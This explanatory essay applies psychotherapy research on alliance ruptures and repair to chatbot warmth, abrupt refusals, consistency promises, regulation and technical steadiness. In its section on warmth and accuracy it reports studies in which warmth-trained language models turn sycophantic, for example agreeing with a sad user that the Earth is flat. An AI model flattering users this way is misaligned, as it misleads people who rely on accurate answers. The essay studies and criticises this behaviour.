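Muran (2019), in *Confessions of a New York rupture researcher*, bases the definition of a rupture on Edward Bordin's 1979 account of the therapeutic alliance, in which client and therapist agree on the goals of therapy and the tasks meant to achieve them, and share an emotional bond. A rupture is a breakdown in any of these. Muran concedes that the idea overlaps with several older ones, including Kohut's "empathic failures", and that this has caused some confusion.

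In a withdrawal rupture, the client or the therapist moves away from the other person or from the work of therapy, for instance by going quiet, changing the subject or agreeing without meaning it. In a confrontation rupture, one of them moves against the other by complaining, defending themselves or trying to take control. Zilcha-Mano and Muran (2024), in *Thinking Transtheoretically About Alliance and Rupture*, relate both types to two needs that people have to balance, protecting the relationship and saying what they want. Someone who withdraws sacrifices the second need for the first, while someone who confronts does the opposite.

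After the brisk reply, the person whose sister cancelled plans might write, "ok, makes sense, thanks", which could be withdrawal or ordinary thanks. A confrontation such as "Did you even read what I wrote?" would be much harder to miss.

Ruptures in this sense are very common, because researchers count small ones. *Alliance Ruptures and Resolutions in Personality Disorders* (Schenk, Fürer and colleagues, 2020) describes a study of ten adolescents with borderline personality disorder in which 72% of sessions contained at least one rupture. Another study, of clients with various diagnoses, found ruptures in almost every session. Clients and therapists report fewer ruptures on questionnaires than trained observers detect.

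### How therapists repair a rupture

A repair can be quick. The therapist clears up a misunderstanding, explains why a task is useful or swaps it for another one, and the two carry on. Jeremy Safran and Muran also described a longer, exploratory kind of repair. With a withdrawn client it goes roughly like this:

1. The therapist notices the withdrawal and draws attention to it without blaming the client.
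2. The client starts to say what is wrong, usually in a hedged way ("it's probably nothing, but...").
3. They explore what makes it hard to say, such as a fear that the therapist will be angry.
4. The client says plainly what they want or need.

When a client is angry, the therapist first takes the complaint seriously and admits any part in causing it. As they talk, the client's anger tends to give way to hurt, and then to a wish that is harder to admit, such as wanting to be looked after.

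Schenk and colleagues reproduce part of a session in which a 16-year-old kept answering questions with "I do not know". Eventually the therapist remarked that the two of them seemed stuck, and asked whether all the questions felt like pressure. The therapist was describing what was happening between them and taking some responsibility for it, rather than offering advice or extra sympathy.

Eubanks, Burckell and Goldfried (2018) found that clinicians generally rated attempts to change the client, such as pointing out patterns in the client's behaviour, as less effective during a rupture but effective in later sessions. There is little firmer evidence. Boswell, Constantino and colleagues (2024), in *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training*, note that researchers don't yet know which repair strategy works for which type of rupture.

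### Do repairs make clients better?

Schenk and colleagues summarise a 2011 meta-analysis of repair and outcome. Eubanks, Muran and Safran did a larger one in *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* (2019) and also pooled studies of training therapists in repair. Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues asked the more basic question of whether clients with more ruptures do worse in *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes* (July 2026). The correlations in the table can range from −1 to 1, and 0 means no association.

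| What goes with a better outcome? | Studies | People | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruptures followed by repair (2011) | 3 | 148 clients | .24 | .09 to .39 |
| Repaired rather than unrepaired ruptures (2019) | 11 | 1,314 clients | .29 | .10 to .47 |
| Training the therapist in repair (2019) | 6 | 276 trainees | .11 | −.09 to .30 |
| More, or more intense, ruptures (2026) | 4 | 301 clients | −.21 | −.29 to −.13 |

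A correlation of .29 is moderate. If half of all clients did well and half had repaired ruptures, this correlation would mean that 64.5% of clients with repaired ruptures did well, compared with 35.5% of the others.

Eubanks, Muran and Safran describe a comparison between repaired and unrepaired ruptures, which can't show whether a repaired rupture is better than no rupture at all. Drug and Alcohol Findings' *Resolving therapist-client tensions may promote recovery* (2018) raised that as an "intriguing possibility". The negative correlation in the 2026 meta-analysis also doesn't support the idea that ruptures are good for people.

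The correlations don't show that repair causes improvement either. Clients who find relationships easier may be both quicker to make up with a therapist and more likely to recover. In one study that Schenk and colleagues review, clients with more severe personality problems had fewer episodes of rupture and repair. The correlation was also weaker when researchers assessed early sessions (.13) than when they assessed the whole course of therapy (.38). One possible reason is that clients who are doing badly leave before much repair can happen.

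Babl and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own result, because clients already doing badly may have more difficulties with their therapists. Their evidence is also limited, since only 4 of the 27 eligible studies reported the figure they needed, and one of those was on a treatment programme for sex offenders. In another, on young people with borderline personality disorder, more ruptures in a late session were associated with better social functioning but worse symptoms.

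Training studies come closer to testing cause and effect, because they change how therapists handle ruptures and then measure how clients do. The pooled effect was small and could easily be due to chance (p = .28), but the confidence interval runs from slight harm to a benefit as large as the main correlation, so the training may well help. *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* found a stronger effect when treatment was brief and when the training was closer to cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured, practical approach. This is mildly encouraging for assistants, whose conversations are also usually brief and practical, but subgroup comparisons within six studies are not very reliable.

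More repairs do not always keep people in therapy. Schenk and colleagues cite one study in which clients with more repairs were less likely to drop out. But in the study of ten adolescents, those who dropped out had received as many repairs per rupture as those who stayed.

### Warmth from moment to moment

Luo, Hopwood and colleagues (2021), in *Using Interpersonal Dimensions of Personality and Personality Pathology*, studied how warmth changes during a rupture. They used the Gloria films, 1960s training films in which one client, Gloria, has a session with each of three well-known therapists. Observers had rated each person's warmth continuously with a joystick, from −1,000 (very cold) to 1,000 (very warm). Other observers rated ruptures in every half-minute segment.

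| Therapist | Therapist's warmth: average | Therapist's warmth: standard deviation | Gloria's warmth: average | Segments with confrontation | Segments with withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carl Rogers | 250 | 39 | 243 | 25% | 14% |
| Albert Ellis | 110 | 58 | 105 | 28% | 14% |
| Fritz Perls | −11 | 114 | −128 | 79% | 23% |

Rogers was the warmest and steadiest, and Perls the coldest and most variable. This doesn't show that steadiness helps, because three sessions are too few to separate the effect of variable warmth from that of low warmth or of what the therapists said. Perls, for example, called Gloria "a phony" and encouraged her to get angry. Within each session, the therapist's warmth had no statistically clear link with ruptures, although with Perls and Ellis, confrontation tended to be higher when the therapist was colder.

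Gloria's own warmth is more useful for thinking about chatbots. She tended to turn colder in the half minute after a confrontation with Perls, but with Rogers she was warmer when she was withdrawing. She smiled while saying she felt nervous, and Luo and colleagues think the smiles hid her frustration that Rogers repeatedly didn't answer her questions. So a friendly message from a user doesn't prove that all is well. The researchers present the study as a proof of concept, and their observers agreed only moderately about withdrawal.

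The developmental psychologist Ed Tronick studied a much faster version of the same process between parents and infants. He calls it a match when the two show the same emotional state at the same moment, and a mismatch when they don't, as when the infant is upset while the mother is cheerful. Repair is the return to a match. *Rethinking Intrusiveness*, which summarises his model, describes mismatches as a normal part of interaction, usually followed by repair.

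How quickly mothers and infants repair a mismatch is linked to the mother's depression and the infant's stress regulation. The review *Disentangling the Dyadic Dance* reports that pairs with a depressed mother took longer to return from a mismatch to a shared positive state. In another study it covers, pairs made a repair about every 6 seconds if the infant's body regulated stress well and about every 10 seconds if it did not.

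*From Early Micro-Temporal Interaction Patterns to Child Cortisol Levels* cites a finding that complicates the case for perfectly steady warmth. Infants whose interactions with their mothers were moderately coordinated tended to become securely attached, while both low and high coordination predicted insecurity. This fits Winnicott's idea of the good-enough mother. But mismatches between mother and infant last only seconds and both help to correct them, whereas an assistant's cool reply stays on the screen until someone writes again.

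### Can models notice and repair a rupture?

*Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (Lee, Zhong and colleagues, September 2026) compared three models with 22 mental health experts. The researchers wrote 21 short conversations between a user and a chatbot, each containing at least one type of rupture from a standard manual. The models labelled all the conversations, and each expert labelled seven. The experts then described how they would repair each rupture and rated the models' attempts from 1 to 5.

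| | Correct broad category | Correct specific type | Average rating of repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 95.2% | 3.14 |
| Gemini 3 | 100% | 100% | 2.95 |
| ChatGPT 5.4 | 100% | 90.5% | 2.88 |
| Experts | 73.4% | 55.8% | not rated |

A label counted as correct if it matched the one the researchers had in mind when they wrote the conversation, so the models' higher scores don't necessarily mean that they judged the conversations better than the experts did. Experts who knew the ideas behind the manual matched the intended labels more often, and many of the experts' supposed errors were reasonable doubts. One expert pointed out that a short answer isn't a rupture if the client always gives short answers. Every conversation contained a rupture, so the test couldn't measure how often a model would report a rupture where there was none.

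The repairs averaged 2.99, with no reliable difference between the models. The experts mainly complained that the models moved on to solutions too soon. They also objected that the models assumed feelings the user hadn't mentioned and sounded scripted, like "a robot trying to be a therapist". Still, several found the replies better than they had expected and reasonable as a first move.

These ratings don't show that models are worse at repair than people, because nobody rated the experts' own repairs. The task also put the models at a disadvantage, because each had to choose one of the manual's ten strategies and write a single reply, while the experts could combine strategies and describe a process lasting several turns. Even so, the models used a narrow range of strategies. Gemini proposed changing the task or goal in 11 of the 21 conversations, which does little to help someone who wanted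 to be heard.

Chai, Yang and colleagues used a system called ALLY, which handles repair over several turns, to generate 228 CBT sessions for *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues* (November 2026). GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, played both counsellor and client. Each simulated client has a state that is hidden from the counsellor, who sees only the conversation, and the software changes this state according to fixed rules. If the counsellor does something the client is sensitive to, such as pressing for details after the client has hesitated, a minor or major rupture begins.

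When the counsellor's software detects a minor rupture, it adds a brief check-in. For a major one it pauses the planned work and goes through four steps:

1. It draws attention to the change in the client.
2. It explores what felt difficult.
3. It acknowledges the counsellor's part in it.
4. It agrees with the client on a different way to continue.

When one client went quiet, the counsellor told him that his answers had become shorter as it asked about specific thoughts, and asked how that had been for him. He replied that he felt pushed to come up with details.

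The system detected 57 of 59 major ruptures (96.6%) and 95 of 117 minor ones (81.2%) within two turns, and raised a false alarm on 29 of 5,635 turns outside ruptures (0.5%). It resolved nearly all the major ruptures. But the simulator's own rules determined when a rupture began and ended, and the simulated clients showed strain in standard ways that are probably easier to spot than a real person's. Twenty licensed therapists rated a sample of the episodes for realism and appropriateness, with average scores of 3.5 to 3.7 out of 5.

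The false alarms would matter more outside the simulation, where ruptures are probably rarer. In these sessions, a new rupture began in about 3% of exchanges. If one began in only 0.1% of an assistant's exchanges and detection worked equally well, 1,000 exchanges would produce about six alarms, five of them false. Repeatedly asking users whether something is wrong might lead them to believe there is a problem.

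ALLY's rules also give a repair score of zero if the counsellor is kind about the client's problem but never addresses the strain between them. This is a design choice based on therapy research, not a finding about chatbot users. After a slightly cool reply, most people may need only a kind one. Nobody seems to have compared a reply that is only kind with one that addresses the strain.

### A gentler refusal

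Some replies hurt because a safety rule has interrupted the conversation, and the assistant can't repair these by dropping the rule. Ni and Yang, who coined a term for the harm they attribute to abrupt refusals, propose a staged procedure that they call the Compassionate Completion Standard. In simplified form, the assistant would:

1. explain early on, before any crisis, that it has safety rules and will say so if one applies;
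2. slow the conversation down when it detects a risk, instead of stopping it;
3. acknowledge the user's distress;
4. explain in plain language what it can't discuss, and ask how that is to hear;
5. offer two to four safe options, such as a calming exercise, a message to a trusted person or a plan for calling a helpline;
6. take responsibility for the limit, with wording such as "These limits are about how I'm designed, not about you";
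7. agree on next steps, check that they suit the user, and leave a way to resume the conversation.

The sixth step seems especially valuable because it gives users an innocent explanation before they think of a worse one. Some of the other sample wording is less convincing. One line offers to continue "within what's safe for both of us", which implies that the assistant is also in danger. Another tells users that they must be feeling overwhelmed, the kind of assumption that Lee and colleagues' experts disliked.

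Ni and Yang describe the procedure as a hypothesis and call for randomised trials, because its extra steps might prolong a dangerous conversation. It could also delay urgent help if the assistant works through every stage with someone in immediate danger. The paper discloses that Ni founded a company that explores human–AI interaction in education and mental health.

### "You seem different today"

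Suppose the user whose sister cancelled writes the next evening that her sister has cancelled again. The assistant gives the brisk reply about people having many reasons for cancelling, and the user answers, "you seem different today".

Several natural replies would be dishonest. "Sorry, I'm a bit tired tonight" invents a feeling. "I had an update this morning" might happen to be true, but the model normally has no way of knowing. "I'm the same as ever, and I care about you just as much" denies what the user noticed and claims an emotion that nobody can verify. "I can hear how abandoned you feel" puts words in the user's mouth. A better reply might be:

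"Thanks for saying so. I can't see our earlier conversations, so I can't compare, but my last reply went straight to advice and skipped over how it felt to be cancelled on again. My tone can vary from one reply to the next, and I can't tell exactly why it came out like that. It doesn't mean you were asking for too much. Did that reply seem different, or was it something else?"

Here the assistant follows a short version of the therapists' steps. It responds to the remark, admits a specific fault that both it and the user can see on the screen, asks about the rest, and leaves advice about the sister for later. It should include the sentence about earlier conversations only if that sentence is true. An assistant with stored memory would need to say something else.

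The explanation is deliberately vague because a model can't reliably tell from inside a conversation why its tone changed. The user's words may have triggered a safety rule, so the reply leaves open whether they influenced the change. It rules out only the conclusion that the user had asked for too much, which is the one most likely to hurt.

The question at the end matters because "different" may not be a complaint. If the user replies, "no, you're just funnier", the assistant can drop the subject. If they write, "you sounded bored of me", it can answer that directly. If they write, "never mind", it could say once that they are welcome to come back to it, then return to talking about their evening. Repeated apologies would make the user feel they had to reassure the assistant.

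Lee and colleagues' experts would probably still find a weakness in this repair. One said of a similar repair that "the person had to tell you that it wasn't genuine". In principle, a model could repair a reply without being told, because it can still read what it wrote. If the user had answered the brisk reply with only "ok", the assistant could have reread that reply and written, "I went to advice rather quickly there. How are you doing tonight?" This doesn't require guessing whether the user is hurt, so it would do very little harm if they weren't.

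### When the user leaves without a word

A model can repair a hurtful reply only if the user writes again. A therapist can phone a client who misses an appointment, and will usually see them the following week. A chat model produces text only when the software gives it something to answer. If a user closes the app after a cool reply, the company's records show only that the conversation ended, as most do once users have what they came for.

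The users most likely to be hurt may also be the most likely to leave without complaining. The rejection-sensitive students in Downey and Feldman's study tended to look for what they had done wrong, and someone who concludes that they have been a nuisance is unlikely to write in.

An assistant can't repair the harm to people who leave without comment. Suppose, hypothetically, that a cool reply hurts 100 people and half of them leave this way. If the assistant notices the problem in 81% of the rest, the rate at which ALLY detected minor ruptures, and half of its repairs work, about 20 of the 100 would get a successful repair. Perfect detection would raise that only to 25.

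A user who does return, still hurt, may open a new session in which the model may not receive the text of its cool reply. Stored memory doesn't necessarily help, since it usually records facts about the user and not how the assistant behaved. For example, if the memory includes only that the user's sister often cancels, the assistant could mention her without knowing that its last reply on the subject had gone badly. If the user then writes, "you were cold last night", an assistant with no record can't tell whether it was. It can say that it can't see that conversation, apologize that the reply came across that way, and ask what the user had hoped to hear.

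Chai and colleagues simulated only single sessions, so their results don't show whether a repair would last until the next one. Schenk and colleagues cite a study of adults with borderline personality disorder. Among those who didn't recover, withdrawal tended to persist from session to session, however well the therapist had repaired it in the previous one. For people like these, and for everyone who leaves without saying anything, it matters more that the first reply isn't cold.

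## How much consistency should an assistant promise?

The weakest promise a company could make is to warn users that its assistant's replies vary in warmth, and the strongest is that every reply will be equally warm. No company could keep the strongest promise, and none should try, because people in different situations need different tones. It would be more sensible to combine the weaker promises with a modest warmth floor, meaning a minimum level of warmth for every reply to a distressed user.

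| Promise | What a company might tell users (invented wording) | What it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that replies vary | "The same message can get a warmer or cooler reply by chance." | Random variation |
| Notice before updates | "We'll tell you two weeks before we change how the assistant talks." | Model updates |
| Steady role and limits | "It will stay an assistant, and it will explain any limit that applies." | Persona drift and refusals |
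| Warmth floor | "If you're upset, the reply will show some care, whatever else it contains." | The coldest replies, whatever the cause |
| Same warmth every time | "It will always be equally warm." | Every change in warmth |

### Telling users what to expect

A company can easily tell users that replies vary, and it can always keep that promise because it is true. The notice doesn't change the cool replies but is meant to stop users from reading them as rejection. The evidence that this would work is mixed. An innocent explanation seemed to protect Downey and Feldman's sensitive students from feeling hurt, but not the excluded Cyberball players.

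The timing of the notice probably matters. Someone who reads it on a sign-up screen in March is unlikely to remember it when they get a curt reply in November. If it appeared under every reply, users would soon stop reading it. It might work better beside the button that regenerates a reply, or in the assistant's answer when a user asks why it seems different. The main risk is that a company would use the notice as an excuse not to fix cold replies.

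Advance notice of an update protects people from discovering the change alone, in the middle of a conversation. Companies can mostly keep a promise to give notice because they choose their release dates. OpenAI announced the removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT 15 days ahead. It gave less warning of a smaller change that same month, an update to the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant meant to make it more conversational and better at adapting its tone. The entry in OpenAI's *Model release notes*, dated 22 January 2026, describes the update as already under way, and few users who confide in ChatGPT are likely to read release notes.

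Companies also change their products by accident. In January 2026, OpenAI mistakenly reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned at its "Extended" setting, and restored the old level on 4 February. That setting doesn't control warmth, but a similar mistake in a model's standing instructions could easily change its manner. Nobody can give advance notice of an accident, and a company that finds a dangerous fault shouldn't wait two weeks to correct it. A company could keep a promise to announce planned changes in advance and disclose all others promptly.

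### A steady role and steady limits

Therapists keep their role and limits steady while their tone varies, and an assistant could aim for the same. It would not present itself as a partner or a friend, and it would explain its safety rules before they interrupt a painful conversation. This would protect users from abrupt refusals and from growing intimacy that disappears when a new session starts. However, some users want that intimacy and would lose it.

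An assistant can break its role with a single kind sentence. In *Who Cares?*, Branch and Covaci instructed one version of GPT-5.2 to be warm and another to be neutral, and gave both the same messages. In one message, a person who hasn't slept for days and thinks that others would be better off without them asks the assistant to stay with them. The warm version urged the person to get immediate help, but it also wrote, "I can stay with you in this conversation". Branch and Covaci point out that this implies a companionship that the system can't provide once the session ends. They recommend a brief acknowledgement followed by clear steps towards human help. Their argument rests on three constructed examples, with no evidence from users, but it is a good reason not to equate a steady role with constant affection.

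A company could keep a promise of consistency only approximately, because an assistant's persona drifts and its refusals depend partly on chance. It would be more honest to promise regular tests with published results than to guarantee that the assistant will never depart from its persona.

### Treating like messages alike

Any promise about warmth has to allow the tone to change with the situation. In another of Branch and Covaci's examples, a person who may have dementia tells the assistant that it sounds like their daughter and asks it to come and sit with them. A very warm reply might confuse the person further, so the two suggest a plainer one may be better. Someone in a panic may need short, practical sentences, and someone with good news doesn't want sympathy.

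An assistant should promise similar care to people who write with similar distress, ask for similar help and face similar risks. The same should hold for one person who sends similar messages on two different evenings. The assistant's tone can reasonably vary with the person's state, request and stated preferences, but not because of a spelling mistake or randomness in how the model generates its reply.

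Equal treatment on average wouldn't be enough. If an assistant is kind to everyone in 90% of replies and curt in the other 10%, one person can get a kind reply on the same night that another gets a curt one. A warmth floor addresses this because it applies to each reply, and the tone can still vary above it to suit the situation. The brisk reply about the sister would probably clear a modest floor if it began, "That sounds disappointing." Adding this wouldn't confirm that people are tired of the writer, and the advice could stay the same.

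Because replies are random, a company couldn't honestly promise that none would fall below the floor, but it could promise a maximum rate. Suppose it wants a user who receives 30 replies while distressed to have no more than a 1% chance of getting a cold one. If the replies are independent, at most about 1 in 3,000 can be cold, which would be hard to achieve and hard to check.

A broken promise might also hurt more than no promise. If a company tells users that its assistant is always kind to people who are upset, a person who gets a cool reply has less reason to attribute it to chance and may conclude that they are the exception. A company that promises a minimum level of warmth should therefore also tell users that replies vary.

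Promising the same warmth every time would add some protection for people who notice a drop from very warm to moderately warm. But it would prevent the assistant from adapting to the situation, and it might encourage stock phrases that soon sound hollow. The promise is also impossible to keep, because warmth depends partly on the reader. A sentence that comforts one person can seem formulaic to another.

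### Does warmth make an assistant less accurate?

Raising an assistant's warmth may make it less truthful. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite them in a warmer style without changing the facts. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. They then asked both the original and warm versions questions with checkable answers about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. In their illustration, a user who feels down says that the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

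| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The averages are at or below the bottom of the range in the paper's abstract, which gives increases of 10 to 30 points. They are still large compared with the original models' error rates, which ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task. The result for sadness matters most here because a warmth floor is meant to protect sad users.

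Any extra training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those versions did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth caused the extra errors in the warm models. Instructing a model to be warm, without extra training, also tended to increase errors, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

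OpenAI told Axios that it can train warmth and sycophancy independently. Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that the two don't separate by default, but leave open whether a company could separate them with effort. The researchers accept that commercial products may use more sophisticated training, and suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, October 2026) challenged this explanation. Shi and colleagues rebuilt the training data as a larger set of 15,870 conversations and added a version that kept the replies' original tone. Training on this version damaged three small models about as much as training on the warm version, and sometimes more. For example, the DeepSeek model's score on mathematics problems fell from 82% to 55% with the original tone and to 59% with the warm tone.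 Shi and colleagues attribute the declines to a mismatch between casual multi-turn conversations and single factual questions.

The two sets of findings may be compatible. Shi and colleagues trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control on three much larger ones. Small models may lose accuracy with almost any retraining of this kind, while larger ones lose it mainly when the training makes them warmer. The cold-trained models may also compare well with the originals because a direct, concise style could improve accuracy whether or not it is cold. Neither explanation has direct support yet.

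Shi and colleagues also tested instructions that asked for warmth only where the content was emotional. With GPT-4o-mini, asking for warmth everywhere cut the score on general knowledge questions from 73% to 62%. Asking for it only where the content was emotional gave the best score of any instruction on those questions and kept the mathematics score within about a point of the baseline. This is fairly good evidence that a company can avoid much of the loss in accuracy by adding warmth only where it is needed.

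Selective warmth also has problems. Even with the best instruction, GPT-4o-mini gave sycophantic answers on 89% of a test designed to provoke them, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 77%. Models trained to match their tone to the task were usually less empathetic than those trained to be warm throughout, which got the highest empathy score in 17 of 18 comparisons. The selective instruction also prohibited unnecessary warmth, and one model sometimes applied this so strictly that its replies to people seeking emotional support scored worse, so a rule about when to be warm can produce the replies that a minimum level of warmth is meant to prevent.

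Setting a minimum level of warmth should reduce accuracy less than making every reply warmer, because most replies would already meet the minimum. If it changed only the coldest 1% of replies to sad users, and the error rate for those replies rose by the full 11.9 percentage points, the error rate across all replies to sad users would rise by only about 0.12 points. The increase would be larger if the training also changed the other 99%. An error in a reply about medication could do far more harm than a cool tone, so the minimum should never take priority over getting the facts right.

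### Would steady warmth make people dependent?

A reliably kind assistant might also be harder to stop using. The largest relevant experiment is a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice that was more professional, or an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

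People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the trial lonelier, socialised less with others and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, after the researchers accounted for their starting levels. But the participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavier use instead of resulting from it. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Most participants used the chatbot lightly (the average was 5.3 minutes a day and the maximum about 28), so the trial provides little evidence about someone who confides in an assistant for hours.

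The comparison between types of chatbot is more informative, because the researchers assigned those at random.

| Type of chatbot | Replies classified as empathetic | Average minutes a day | Emotional dependence compared with text, at equal time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 47% | 4.4 | – |
| Neutral voice | 29% | 5.6 | −0.07 |
| Engaging voice | 43% | 6.2 | −0.11 |

For a given amount of use, people who used the engaging voice were the least dependent. If warmth alone caused dependence, the neutral voice should have done best. Among heavy users, the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more compulsive use than text was. These results are evidence against the idea that a company can protect people simply by making its assistant less warm.

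However, comparing voice and text at equal time leaves out any harm that an engaging voice causes by keeping people talking. People spent about 42% longer each day with the engaging voice than with text, and longer use was associated with more dependence. Voice and text also differ in many ways besides warmth.

Some kinds of warmth may be safer than others. Participants who felt that the chatbot recognised and cared about their negative feelings socialised more with other people, while those who felt that it shared their emotions were more dependent on it. Fang and colleagues treat these links as hypotheses because the experiment didn't control how people perceived the chatbot. The links are consistent with the case for a minimum standard of warmth that requires the assistant to attend to the user's feelings but not to claim any of its own.

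The trial didn't compare steady warmth with varying warmth, so it can't show which leads to more dependence. Research on intermittent reinforcement suggests that unpredictable kindness might be at least as hard to give up as steady kindness. A company that sets a minimum level of warmth should watch whether its heaviest users talk to the assistant for longer and see less of other people.

### Letting users set the tone

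Some people would rather choose an assistant's manner than accept what a company considers kind. Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Flexible*, gave 60 people sliders for eight personality traits and had them talk to a chatbot about a stressful deadline, a nightmare and a difficult team project. Participants wanted different manners for different tasks, and some kept adjusting the sliders as they talked. In all three situations, though, they still preferred a basic level of engagement, helpfulness and decency. This pattern is consistent with promising a minimum standard and letting users adjust everything above it.

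Participants valued the control and reported more trust in the chatbot, but they also came to see it as more human, which could make a cool reply more hurtful. The researchers avoided upsetting material (the nightmare involved a giant talking sandwich), so the study can't show what people want when in real distress.

ChatGPT already lets users choose a base style and adjust characteristics such as warmth and use of emoji. These settings change the typical reply but don't guarantee that each reply will stay close to it. A user who has turned warmth up to the maximum may be more disappointed by a brisk answer. Settings also depend on the user to adjust them, and someone crying at midnight is unlikely to open a menu first.

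Users who have asked for bluntness are a difficult case. Overriding that choice whenever they seem sad would be patronising, but someone who wanted terse answers about spreadsheets may not want them after a bereavement. The assistant could ask once whether the person still prefers a blunt tone and then respect the answer, and it can be blunt without showing contempt.

### What the companies promise today

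OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes the default style in the February 2025 revision as warm, empathetic and helpful, and adaptable to the user. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) committed to further transparency when it adapts its models' behaviour "in significant ways". This is close to a promise of notice, but it sets no timeframe and doesn't require OpenAI to tell users in advance. The company also acknowledged that its models did not yet fully match the document.

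OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026 around five values, one of which is care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) defines care as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing work people can rely on. That definition sets no minimum level of warmth. OpenAI also retired much of its detailed guidance on style, a change that Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) highlights too.

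OpenAI's change to its Model Spec may make an assistant's tone harder to predict. In the 2025 version, OpenAI defended detailed defaults by arguing that a model is less predictable for people when it has to work everything out from general principles. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* emphasizes models that understand human values well enough to use good judgement where their instructions don't settle the matter. Better judgement could produce more fitting replies and still leave users less sure what to expect. The practical difference may be small, since Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

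*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests for whether OpenAI's models follow its Model Spec. If OpenAI wrote a minimum level of warmth into the Spec, it could add tests for it and publish how often each model falls below it.

Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. It compares Claude to an actor who adapts tone and style to the setting while keeping the same underlying values and personality. Anthropic wants Claude to tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere, and to refuse to demean them against their wishes, even if the business deploying Claude instructs otherwise. Under these aims, Claude's role and limits would stay steady, and users would always get at least basic respect. The brisk reply about the sister would meet that minimum because it demeans nobody. Anthropic also acknowledges that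 its training methods are imperfect and that Claude may not fit the description in every way.

### What the law requires

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is not human where a reasonable person might be misled, and to maintain a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. It adds protections for minors, including regular reminders to take a break. As enacted, it doesn't regulate changes in a chatbot's manner or require companies to give notice before withdrawing a chatbot. Even if the law had been in force when Replika suddenly removed erotic roleplay, the company would not have broken it merely by acting suddenly.

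An earlier draft of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, a provision aimed at designs that keep people hooked. Legislators dropped this provision before the bill passed. No other provision in the bill came as close to addressing variable warmth, though it is doubtful whether a kind reply that occurs by chance would have counted as a reward.

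China's internet regulator proposed rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. A provider that took a feature offline would have to handle this properly, for example by telling users in advance or making a public statement. Such a rule would help people whose companion is about to disappear, but not people whose companion stays available and becomes colder.

General consumer law may matter more once a company makes a promise. In the United States, a business that doesn't live up to a specific public claim about its product can face legal action for deception. This gives companies a reason to keep their language vague. Publishing a measured rate of cold replies, along with the method, would probably carry less legal risk than advertising an assistant as always kind.

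## How can a model be made steadier?

A company can change how its software picks words, what text the model receives, how the model calculates while it runs, or the model itself through training. These changes become more expensive and go deeper roughly in that order. They also address different problems. For example, a setting that makes replies to the same message more alike won't stop the typical reply from shifting over a long conversation.

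| Remedy | Effect on random variation | Effect on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Lower temperature or deterministic serving | Reduces it | Little or none |
| Discarding replies below a warmth floor | Removes most cold replies | Helps only once replies fall below the floor |
| Repeating the persona instructions | Possibly some | Slows it |
| Limiting activations | Probably little | Reduces it |
| Training with a penalty for cold replies | Should make cold replies rarer | Helps only if training includes long conversations |
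| Training for a consistent persona | Unclear | Reduces it |

The main studies of these remedies used coding sessions, invented characters and simulated patients. None recruited distressed people, and few measured anything close to warmth.

### Lower temperature and deterministic serving

Lowering the temperature takes one line of code. In the example of the two openings, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 cut the share of replies with the practical opening from 18% to 5%. This helps only where the model already favours the warm wording.

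Deterministic serving goes further by combining a fixed choice of words (temperature 0, or a fixed seed) with calculations that don't depend on how busy the server is, so identical input always produces an identical reply. Early versions greatly reduced throughput, the amount of text a server can generate in a given time. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the loss at about 61.5% for the original method from Thinking Machines Lab and about 34% for a later version. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one request needing determinism could cut the throughput of a whole batch by 56%, and suggests that this may be why companies mostly kept the method for debugging and verification. The slowdown has since shrunk sharply. In *Detent* (2026), Xin, Feng and colleagues served two open models deterministically at 1.04 to 1.17 times the usual time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for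 existing deterministic modes.

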